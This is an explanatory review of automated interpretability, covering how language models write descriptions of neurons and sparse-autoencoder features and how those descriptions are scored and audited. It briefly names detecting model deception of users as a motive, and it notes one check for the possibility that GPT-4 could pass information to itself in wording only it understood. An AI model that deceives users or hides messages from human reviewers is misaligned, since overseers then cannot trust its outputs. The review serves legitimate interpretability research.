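# Automated descriptions of neurons and features, and how to evaluate them

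## How a language model describes a neuron and how the description is scored

Automated interpretability is a group of methods for finding out what the individual parts of a neural network respond to. Training sets the numbers inside the network without assigning them meanings, so researchers have to work out the meanings afterwards. To automate this work, a language model receives texts that strongly activate one part of another network and writes a short description of what the texts have in common, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". A separate test then measures how well the description fits. Part of the motive is safety. OpenAI, whose 2023 study made the method widely known, eventually wanted to look inside models for biased shortcuts or deception of users that may not be apparent from their outputs.

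### Neurons, features and how many there are

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron in the model produces a single number, called its activation. A typical neuron's activation is high on only a small share of tokens. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that outputs one number for a given input. The simplest unit is a neuron, and a weighted combination of neurons is also a unit. The network that contains the unit is called the subject model, and the language model that writes the description is called the explainer.

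Many neurons seem to have several unrelated functions, which makes them harder to label. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network that runs out of neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

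If that is right, neurons are poor units to describe, and a better unit is needed. Researchers usually get one from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to represent the subject model's activations using a few active entries from a very long list, and to rebuild the original activations from those entries. Each entry is a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so the same describing and scoring methods apply to it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a very small, single-layer language model.

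There are far too many neurons or features for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, the model that OpenAI studied, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. At five minutes a neuron, one person would need about 25,600 hours, close to thirteen years of full-time work, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by today's standards. Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, which is why the research group EleutherAI built the open-source labelling system presented in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

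### OpenAI's procedure

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do both the describing and the checking. They began by running a large sample of text through GPT-2 XL and recording how strongly each neuron activated on each token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, put the sample at 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data, which makes about 3.8 million tokens. For each neuron the team then picked out the five excerpts containing the highest activations. (Accounts differ on these figures: Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, give 50,000 texts and the top 20.)

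The explainer, GPT-4, received the chosen excerpts as a list with one token and its activation per line, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. The team gave it texts that strongly activated the neuron because these led to better descriptions than random texts did.

To test the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of an excerpt, given only the description and the excerpt's text. A model in this role is called the scorer or, in OpenAI's term, the simulator. It has no other information about the neuron, so if its predictions are accurate, the description must have contained what was needed to make them.

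The last step compares the predictions with the real activations. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_s}$$

Here $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the real activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

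Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. Subtracting the average gives −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the neuron and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. The products of the paired values add up to 60, and the squares add up to 48 and 80, so the correlation is 60 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, or about 0.97. The score is close to the maximum of 1 even though the scorer missed the weak activation on the last token. If the scorer had instead predicted 10 on the last token and 0 on the others, the score would have been 0.

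Doubling every prediction to 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 leaves the score at 0.97, because the numerator and the denominator both double. This is sensible, since the scorer cannot tell from a phrase like "days of the week" whether the neuron reaches 2 or 20 on "Wednesday".

The choice of excerpts matters as much as the formula. On purely random text, a neuron may never activate, which makes $\sigma_a$ zero and the correlation undefined. OpenAI therefore mixed top-activating excerpts with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score uses five of each. With this mixture, a description of a polysemantic neuron can still score well even if it covers only what the neuron does at its strongest activations.

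Bills and colleagues had a more demanding test as well, which they treated as the standard for the cheaper one. In ablation scoring, the experimenter runs the subject model with the neuron's real activations replaced by the predicted ones and looks at how much the model's output changes. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

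where $m(x)$ stands for the model's normal next-token probabilities on text $x$, and JSD (the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens) measures how far two sets of probabilities lie apart. The numerator is the disturbance from using the predicted activations $s(x)$, and the denominator is the disturbance from fixing the neuron at its average value $\mu$. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. The test is expensive to run, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable stand-in. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was passing information to itself in wording that only it could use.

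### What the 2023 study found

OpenAI released a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI interprets as meaning that the description accounts for most of what the neuron does at its strongest. Huang and colleagues, who later audited a sample of these descriptions, put the number at 1,700, or about 0.6 percent of the neurons. OpenAI judged most of the well-described neurons to be not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons.

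Scores were lower in deeper layers and fell steeply for larger subject models. They rose slowly as the explainer model got stronger, but GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those people wrote. Scores also rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

The team also tested whether combinations of neurons are easier to describe than individual neurons. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the combination so that its activations better matched those predicted from the description, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting combinations had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for individual neurons. This suggests that GPT-2 XL contains things that are easier to describe than its neurons, but the gap probably overstates the difference, because the search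 optimizes each combination for the same score used to evaluate it.

Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list in the explainer's prompt with the plain excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score rose from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4 it was 0.17 for both layouts. They also rated descriptions from 1 to 5, without knowing which layout had produced each one, and gave GPT-4's an average of about 4.4. The neurons they rated came from a pool that OpenAI's scores had marked as fairly interpretable, yet descriptions of neurons from the same pool had simulation scores of only about 0.23. Some of that gap may come from their use of the weaker GPT-3.5 as scorer. Still, a description can evidently look right to a person reading the neuron's strongest examples and be of little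 help in predicting its activations.

These figures are specific to a small old model and the language models of 2023. The limits that OpenAI named are less dated. A short phrase cannot capture a neuron with many functions, or one that responds to a concept people have no word for. The descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Because a description records a correlation without the mechanism behind it, even one with a high score could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. OpenAI also acknowledged that the procedure takes a great deal of computing.

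### Too narrow and too broad

Two older measures, precision and recall, show whether a description is too broad or too narrow, which a single correlation does not. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that fit the description.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate precision and recall with an imaginary "pets" neuron and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The description "dog" fits two pictures, and the neuron is active on both, so precision is perfect, but it misses the cat, so recall is two thirds. "Animal" fits all six pictures, including the three that activate the neuron, so recall is perfect but precision is one half. The last column below gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high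 only when both are high.

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall alone cannot distinguish "animal" from "pet", and precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "cat". This matters in practice because a very common check, asking people whether a description fits a unit's strongest examples, measures only recall.

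The simulation score has a milder form of the same weakness. EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. This is partly because the top-activating texts all contain "don't stop" or "won't stop", and the handful of random texts mixed in with them seldom contain a plain "stop" that could expose the mistake. In EleutherAI's own tests, detection and fuzzing, the scorer makes simpler yes-or-no judgments about passages or marked tokens.

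### Leaving neurons and coming back

Low scores like OpenAI's were one reason the field turned from neurons to SAE features. Another was the 2023 Anthropic study in which, as Cammarata notes, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. For about three years, most work on descriptions focused on features. In late 2026, researchers, including some of the same people, began to make the case for neurons again.

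Cammarata had the original idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The October essay argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, and that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of a single job during training. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. The 2023 project had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two percentages come from different measures on different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much progress has been made. Cammarata also warns that the newer figure depends on what counts as one job and on how far into the weak activations one looks.

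In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, though, for the reason the "stop" example shows.

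Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, study what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than which texts activate it. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Because these texts are unrelated, the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it, and its automated description does not mention "John".

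Not everyone accepts the revival. Christopher Potts of Stanford University, one of the auditors of OpenAI's descriptions, regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to a summary of press coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron has a clean description, following what a larger model is doing requires reading more descriptions.

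Whichever unit researchers settle on, how to validate descriptions remains an open problem. Researchers still mostly judge a description by how well it predicts activations on existing text. They want automatically generated test inputs, which could include the plain "stop" that a random sample leaves out, and stricter statistical tests of whether a description is true of its unit. They also want descriptions to cover more than the text that activates a unit, including the unit's effects on the output, as with the "John" neuron, and how features relate to one another.

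## Choosing examples and testing descriptions on existing text

OpenAI gave its explainer only the five excerpts on which a neuron was most active, all from one body of text. The resulting descriptions can be wrong because of the choice of text, or because the excerpts show only the neuron's strongest activations. Researchers have since changed how they pick examples, and they also test descriptions on passages where the neuron or feature is weakly active or inactive.

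### What top-activating examples hide

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had human annotators interpret parts of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The annotators interpreted each part, such as a neuron, by reading the sentences that activated it most. They found very different meanings for the same part depending on which dataset the sentences came from.

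A neuron could therefore seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. The same was true of linear combinations of neurons, which are weighted sums of several neurons' activations. A researcher with only one dataset would have had no reason to suspect the other meanings.

The team traced the illusion to two causes. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. The other is the geometry of how BERT arranges text in its activation space.

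The result for combinations had a precedent in image models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues collected the images that most activated single units and random directions, which are combinations of units with randomly chosen weights. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that single units were no better than random combinations for inspecting what a network represents.

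They judged the images by eye, however, and a stricter comparison gave a different result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well units matched specific visual concepts, then replaced the units with random combinations of them. Interpretability fell significantly, and for most concepts a single unit was the better match. So single units in those networks did differ from random directions, even though their top images looked no more meaningful. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a unit is a natural part of the network.

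A pattern that holds in every dataset is still only a correlation. If the passages that activate a unit most strongly all come from recipes, the unit may respond to food, to quantities such as "two cups", or to sentences that open with a command. Recipes contain all of these, so we cannot tell from these passages which one the unit responds to.

### EleutherAI's pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (ICML 2025) presents a three-stage system that partly fixes the first two problems. The team released the code as a library called delphi.

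The team first ran 10 million tokens of text through two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded where each SAE feature was active. In a Gemma autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, 15 percent of the features were never active, and 30 percent were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the autoencoder's own training data, these shares fell to 1 and 15 percent. The choice of text therefore affects which features get a description.

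In the second stage, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature was active. Each passage had marks around the active tokens and ended with a list of their activations. Short passages kept the cost to about \$200 per million features, but the team expected poor descriptions of features that depend on longer stretches of text.

The last stage is scoring. In the main experiments, the scorer saw 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that do not. The activating passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the feature's activations, from weakest to strongest. The team settled for yes-or-no answers because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting its activation mostly means predicting whether it is active at all.

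### Detection and fuzzing

The two main scores are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer reads the description and a plain passage, then decides whether the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those tokens fit the description.

Suppose a feature is active on numbers in recipes, such as "two" in "Add two eggs and stir", and a detection test for it has ten passages. Five are from recipes, and all of them activate the feature. The other five are from elsewhere and don't activate it, though three contain a number ("The two teams met in March"). With the description "numbers", the scorer marks all five recipes as activating, but also the three other passages with numbers, so it gets 7 out of 10 right. With the description "recipes", it gets all 10 right.

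Suppose the fuzzing test has ten recipe passages, five with the number marked and five with some other word marked, such as "stir". The description "numbers" scores 10 out of 10. The description "recipes" gives the scorer no way to tell the marked words apart, so the scorer answers yes every time and gets 5 right, no better than guessing. Only "numbers in recipes" gets a perfect score on both tests.

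Real features show the same split. The explainer described one Gemma feature as verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It identifies the right kind of word, but such verbs appear in so much text that it barely helps to pick out the right passages.

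Fuzzing can also be too easy. A description of a feature for web links scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. To do well on simulation, the scorer had to work out which part of a link activates the feature, while in fuzzing it mostly had to notice whether the marked text was a link.

How well fuzzing works depends on how the wrongly marked passages are made. In the first version of the system, from July 2024, EleutherAI made them by marking randomly chosen inactive tokens in passages that do activate the feature. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that the scorer was very bad at spotting these passages. They suspected that the task was too hard for it.

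The 2025 paper adds two scores that need less compute. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict active passages more than inactive ones. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors, then checks whether the active passages are closer to the description than the inactive ones.

### Which examples to show the explainer

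For more than 500 features, the EleutherAI team also compared descriptions written from the passages that activated the feature most strongly, from random active passages, and from passages spread evenly over the activation range. The table gives the median scores from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
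|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (description of a random feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences are small, partly because each method has a different weakness. Descriptions based on the strongest passages are specific and better at ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy drops faster as activations get weaker. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations cover more of the weak ones but are sometimes too broad to be useful.

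In one example of the first failure, the explainer saw only a feature's strongest passages and described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When shown passages from the whole range, it added the words "buff" and "Buffy", as in the television series, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest passages led to a clear description about food and eating that scored 0.89, while the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

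It is debatable whether a description should cover weak activations at all. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI observed that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept the feature seems to represent. On that view, the feature may really be about buffers, and its activation on "Buffy" may be noise. But predicting when the feature will be active requires the longer description. If the team had tested only on the passages with the strongest activations, as many earlier evaluations did, it would have missed the narrow description's weakness.

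Other choices mattered less. Going from 10 to 40 examples raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and going to 60 brought no further gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote descriptions about as good as Llama's. A person's descriptions of 100 features scored about the same as the models' on fuzzing and detection, but better on simulation (0.36, against about 0.3 for the two models).

### Cost, human ratings and neurons

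The main attraction of the new scores was their price. The paper gives these estimates for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time:

| Score | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | \$588 | \$5,500 |
| Fuzzing | \$676 | \$6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | \$3,600 | \$31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | \$18,700 | \$219,100 |

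The cheaper form of simulation requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which providers of the best closed models did not offer. Embedding scoring cost even less, about \$50.

To test whether the scores that need less compute agree with human judgment, the team asked people to rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, which ran from descriptions unrelated to the passage to those that correctly accounted for the active tokens. They compared the ratings with each score using the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two measures rank the same items. Fuzzing had the highest correlation with the human ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding were much lower, at 0.34 and 0.32.

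With 81 descriptions, the gap between fuzzing and the next two is too small to rank them, but the last two are clearly worse. The ratings also mostly reward recall, because they record how well a description fits a passage. A score can therefore agree with them without being good at catching descriptions that are too broad.

SAE features scored higher than neurons on the same tests. In Gemma, the median detection score was 0.74 for the larger autoencoder's features and 0.59 for neurons. In Llama, the figures were 0.83 and 0.53, so the neuron score was barely above that of a random description. However, the setup suits features because it treats a unit as either on or off, and neurons in these models are rarely exactly zero. The team therefore counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Counting the top 256 instead gave the same or slightly lower scores.

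### Asking people about more than the strongest examples

Most human studies of descriptions measure only recall, because raters see just the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted raters to help estimate the correlation between description and activation over a whole dataset, for neurons in two image models. Raters saw a description and a set of images, and selected the images that matched the description.

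Having people label every image would cost about \$600 for a single description. A small random sample is cheaper, but most concepts are rare, so the sample may contain no image that fits. The team therefore used importance sampling. They drew images more often if the neuron was strongly active on them and if SigLIP, an automatic image-and-text model, judged that the description fitted. They then estimated the correlation from a weighted average:

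$$\rho \approx \frac{w_1 a_1 c_1 + w_2 a_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n a_n c_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = p_i / q_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of images drawn, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is the raters' label, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weight $w_i = p_i/q_i$ corrects for uneven sampling, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of drawing image $i$ under even and uneven sampling. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as under even sampling counts for a tenth as much. Sampling this way cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

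Rater error was the other problem. Raters on the crowdsourcing site were wrong about 13 percent of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1 percent of images and two raters both say they see it in one, Bayes' rule puts the probability that it is there at only 31 percent:

$$\frac{0.87^2\times 0.01}{0.87^2\times 0.01+0.13^2\times 0.99}\approx 0.31$$

The team combined ratings this way, using SigLIP's guess as the starting probability, and needed about a fifth as many ratings. Together, the two methods lowered the estimated cost of the study from \$108,000 to \$720.

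Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated 1,000 descriptions, covering 200 neurons and five methods. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19. The two methods that use large language models to write descriptions scored about 0.12, no better than simpler methods. The team thinks this is partly because those two methods use only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and produce descriptions that are too specific, much as EleutherAI found with text.

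Linear Explanations, the winning method, also relies on SigLIP, which may have helped it here. When the team replaced SigLIP's guesses with a fixed starting probability, the method still came first on both models, but its lead over the runner-up was only slightly larger than the margin of error. Language models may do better on SAE features, which are less often polysemantic than neurons.

### The method in use in 2026

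Recent work follows EleutherAI's approach fairly closely. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-written text designed so that people can check its decisions. The detector uses only SAE features with reliable descriptions.

For each feature, they sorted documents into groups by how strongly the feature was active, with a separate group for inactive documents. A Gemini model read 10 documents from across the groups and wrote a description of at most 20 words. It then predicted the groups of 50 documents using only the description. The score was the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true groups, and they kept features that scored above 0.7. Between 34 and 66 percent of the features with a positive score passed, depending on the autoencoder and dataset.

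A high score still did not guarantee a precise description. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into exact text-matching rules and compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Random inactive passages make an easy test, as the "stop" example showed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses a harder test, with passages where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. For the invented recipe feature, these passages might contain numbers in chemistry instructions. In the same study, two language models write descriptions and test each other's, so neither tests its own.

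Harder passages help only if the dataset contains them. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the dataset without "Hello" before it, the explainer will probably describe the feature as responding to the word "Tom", and that description will get a perfect score. No sample from the same dataset would reveal the mistake, so someone has to write a sentence such as "Goodbye Tom" and run it through the model.

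## Testing descriptions with new inputs and interventions

Researchers can write test sentences that a dataset may not contain, such as "Goodbye Tom", and include as many rare words, near misses and opposites as they need. They can also change a unit's activation while the model runs to check whether the description fits the unit's effect on the output.

### An audit of OpenAI's descriptions

Huang and colleagues used both kinds of test on OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly chose 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so their results cover only descriptions that had done very well on OpenAI's own test.

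They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all strings that fit it and no others. To find strings that fit the description but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence around each. To find strings that activate the neuron but don't fit the description, they searched a large body of text for activating strings and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid and removed the rest.

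The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of the strings that fitted their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the strings that activated the neurons didn't fit the descriptions. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about their own neurons.

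The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's scores, so a higher OpenAI score within this group did not indicate a better description. But all 300 OpenAI scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. OpenAI's score may still separate good descriptions from very bad ones.

Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how a bad description can get a high score. The neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses five top-activating passages, which contain "2000", and five random ones. The error will normally show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If 0.1 percent of passages do, the chance that at least one of the five does is

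$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the description can get a perfect score. If the test sentences come from the description itself, half of them contain "2001", and precision is 0.5.

The real errors were often informative. One neuron, described as "days of the week", was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and tended to be inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on words for "minor". At least six of 100 descriptions with recall errors missed opposites in this way. More often, the neuron was also active on a coherent but unrelated concept, as expected if it is polysemantic.

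The audit counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero, while OpenAI had claimed only that high-scoring descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the recall errors may therefore come from weak activations that OpenAI never meant to cover. Weak activations can't explain the precision errors, because in those cases the neuron was not active at all.

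### Swapping activations between prompts

The second part of the audit tested whether neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001, and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter runs the first prompt and records the neuron's activation, then runs the second prompt with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year to later layers, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year, at least for this task. Huang and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and score it by the share of prompt pairs on which the output changes as expected.

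They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior, so they swapped groups of neurons. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 27 percent of OpenAI's descriptions. For each concept they used two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming a country's capital. They picked neurons in three ways: by OpenAI's score for a relevant description, at random, and by how closely a neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test prompts.

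On most tasks, the neurons picked by description changed the answer about as often as random ones. Number neurons changed it more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons picked by their activations. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

The failure of single neurons to change the answer is weak evidence against their descriptions. A model may represent a year with many neurons, so the others make up for the one that changed. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the descriptions, because it shows that fairly small groups could change the answer and that the descriptions were little help in finding them. But the method that did find them had an advantage, because it used the test words themselves.

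### Using tests to improve descriptions

If a test shows that a description is wrong, the explainer can revise it. OpenAI found in 2023 that revising after counterexamples raised the descriptions' scores, and later researchers have developed methods based on such revision.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test descriptions on "close negatives", sentences that don't activate the feature but are chosen for their similarity to sentences that do. Their explainer also builds a tree of successive revisions and writes each description in separate components, which suits polysemantic features. They report that both changes to the explainer improved the descriptions, and that close negatives revealed biases in earlier methods.

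Counterexamples can also undermine a whole class of descriptions. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Inserting a few associated tokens into text without reasoning activated between 45 and 90 percent of these features, depending on the setup. This suggests that many of them respond to wording typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and not to reasoning itself.

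*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts such tests as stronger evidence than prediction on unseen text. The survey also calls for a description to distinguish its feature from similar ones. This requirement is hard to meet because many features can share one description, as McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*.

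In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave the whole process to AI agents. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes several descriptions. For each one, it writes a test sentence, runs it through the subject model and checks how active the feature is. It then accepts, rejects or revises the description, or tries another sentence. If it accepts several descriptions, the final text can include them all.

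One feature had the description "English negative contractions" with "n't". The agents tested "won't" and "don't", but neither activated the feature, so they narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". This real case matches the invented "2000 and 2001" example.

Han and colleagues compared their descriptions with those from the standard method on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, using GPT-5 for both. Their main measure, generative accuracy, is the share of sentences written from the description that activate the feature to at least half its previous maximum. It was higher for their descriptions in all 12 layers tested, by 29 to 458 percent, with the largest gain from 0.12 to 0.67. The average over the 12 layers rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the average correlation between predicted and real activations on existing text rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

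The gap between the two gains makes sense, because existing text contains few of the near misses the agents corrected for. But a description can be too narrow without losing generative accuracy, and this measure closely resembles the test the agents used to revise their descriptions. The study also covers only ten features per layer. Each turn used about 26,500 tokens, more than EleutherAI needed for a complete detection test of one feature, so using agents on millions of features would be expensive.

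*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to neurons in image models. The method selects neurons that respond much more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, groups each neuron's top images, and matches each group to phrases from a fixed list. An image generator then makes new pictures from each phrase. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron is more active than on 99 percent of ordinary images. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26, though both phrases had been matched to images that strongly activated it.

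On a standard image classifier, the average rate was 86 percent, against 58 percent for the best earlier method. The 86 percent is inflated by a verification step, in which the team discarded descriptions with below-average rates and recomputed the average. Without this step the average was 73 percent, and both figures leave out neurons with no clear preference. Tests with generated images also depend on the generator. On a model trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from the generated pictures, the rate fell to 75 percent.

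### Right about inputs, wrong about effects

A unit's activation depends on the layers before it, while its effect depends on how the layers after it use that activation. A description can therefore be right about which texts activate a unit but wrong about what happens when someone amplifies it or switches it off.

More text of the same kind may not show which description is right. Suppose two activations, *a* and *b*, are always equal in ordinary text. The output could equal *a*, *b*, or 3*a* − 2*b*, and ordinary text couldn't distinguish these because all three give the same number. If both activations are 2 and we set only *a* to zero, the output falls by 2 in the first case, stays the same in the second and falls by 6 in the third.

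Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the observed data, the data alone cannot determine the size or sign of the effect. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed this probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations much less.

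One study tested two ways to predict whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in activation, got the direction right in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where switching off the feature had any effect. Predictions from how activations and outputs vary together were right in 17 to 35 percent. One likely reason for the low figure is that the second method predicts no change for a feature that is inactive on the last token. The study is about selecting features, not describing them, but descriptions usually rest on the same kind of evidence.

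### Describing and scoring effects

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. This effect is much easier to describe than the texts that activate the feature, which have no simple description, and the feature's detection score was only about 0.6. It tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, but to predict those places a scorer would have to do much of the model's own next-word prediction.

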